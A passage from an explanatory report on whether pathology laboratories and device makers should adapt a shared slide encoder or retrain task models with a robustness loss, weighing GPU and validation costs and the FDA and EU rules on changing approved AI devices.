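| New laboratory with no stored features | 50 | 0 | 30 | 1.7 tasks |
| Archive the size of Mount Sinai's collection | 50 | 1,800 | 30 | 62 tasks |
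| Only a brief search for the best strength | 50 | 400 | 5 | 90 tasks |

A new laboratory should therefore consider an adapted encoder from the start, because it has no features to replace and would recover the cost by its second task.

The formula counts re-extraction once, but a laboratory may process only the slides that each task needs. If every task uses different slides and re-extracting them takes *r* GPU-hours, the condition becomes *N* > *A* / (*c* − *r*). If *r* is 20, adaptation breaks even at five tasks. If *r* is 30 or more, it never breaks even, because re-extracting the slides for each task takes at least as many GPU-hours as the robustness loss would have added.

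### How can validation reverse the result?

If every task model needs repair, the laboratory has to validate all of them under either approach. When some already work well, it can apply a robustness loss to only the others and avoid revalidating the working models. Replacing the shared encoder changes the inputs to every task model, so the working ones need validation too.

Suppose a laboratory has *n* task models and only *k* need repair. If *V* is the cost of retraining and validating one model, adaptation is cheaper when

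$$ck > A + R + (n-k)V$$

Suppose 20 of 25 task models need repair and the compute figures from the example still apply. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the robustness loss would cost $1,500 for the 20 models and adaptation would cost $1,125. Adaptation would save $375 on compute alone.

Suppose that validating a model takes 400 slides, as in the earlier example of a new scanner. If a pathologist spends five minutes on each slide and costs $150 an hour, validation costs $5,000 per model. Validating the five models that needed no repair adds $25,000 to the cost of adaptation, even before retraining, and just one such model would have been enough to reverse the result.

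The laboratory could avoid this expense by keeping the old encoder for those five models. At 500 tiles per second, running a second encoder on a new slide would take about 15 seconds and cost roughly one cent. It would have to maintain two encoders and store two sets of features, but this would usually be much cheaper than validating models that already work.

Skipping validation after a change of encoder would be risky even if benchmark averages improve, because a laboratory could not tell from the average which of its own tasks would get worse. SPECTRA raised average performance on CPTAC, but it lowered AUROC for grading squamous lung cancers with all seven encoders, by between 0.016 (UNI2-h) and 0.085 (Phikon-v2). All seven improved on another lung cancer task, which classifies the tumour's immune environment.

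### What happens when the model is part of an approved device?

A company that sells a tumour detector may also need a regulator's permission to change it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) advises manufacturers on preparing a plan for such changes to devices that use AI. According to a summary of an earlier version of the guidance by the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024), the FDA authorises the planned changes as part of the original application, and the manufacturer can then make them without submitting a new one.

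Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, reports that the plan has to describe the changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. A plan can therefore let the manufacturer avoid a new application, but the manufacturer still has to validate the changes. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, add that the guidance sets out when a change still requires a new submission.

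Under these requirements, retraining a task model with a robustness loss seems the easiest method to plan, because it affects one device and the manufacturer can specify the data, the range of loss strengths and the minimum accuracy in advance. For a correction that each hospital has to fit, the plan could specify the formula, the number of slides and a test that the corrected model must pass. Each hospital would then follow the same procedure to get its own correction values.

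A manufacturer could plan in advance to adapt its current encoder to a list of new scanners, and to use the adapted encoder only if its accuracy on a fixed test set does not fall. A plan to switch to whichever encoder is best in two years would probably be too vague, because the manufacturer could not yet describe the change or assess its impact.

The European Union regulates software that analyses tissue slides mainly under its In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, and software for X-rays or brain scans under its Medical Device Regulation. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organisation called a notified body assesses the manufacturer's compliance. The manufacturer generally has to tell the notified body about substantial changes and may need its approval before introducing them. A new encoder, correction or task model could count as a substantial change, because any of them can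 change the device's diagnosis.

The EU's AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems are being phased in, also allows for planned changes. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which means an unplanned change that affects its compliance with the Act or a change to its intended purpose. If the manufacturer included an encoder update in the original assessment, the update might therefore not need a new assessment under the Act, but it could still need approval under the device regulations.

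Both jurisdictions authorise the device, not the encoder inside it. If 20 approved products use the same encoder, its developer can release a more robust version once, but the manufacturers have to assess the change for all 20 products. Until they do, they can keep using a frozen copy of the old weights, so a flaw may remain in clinical use long after the developer has corrected it.
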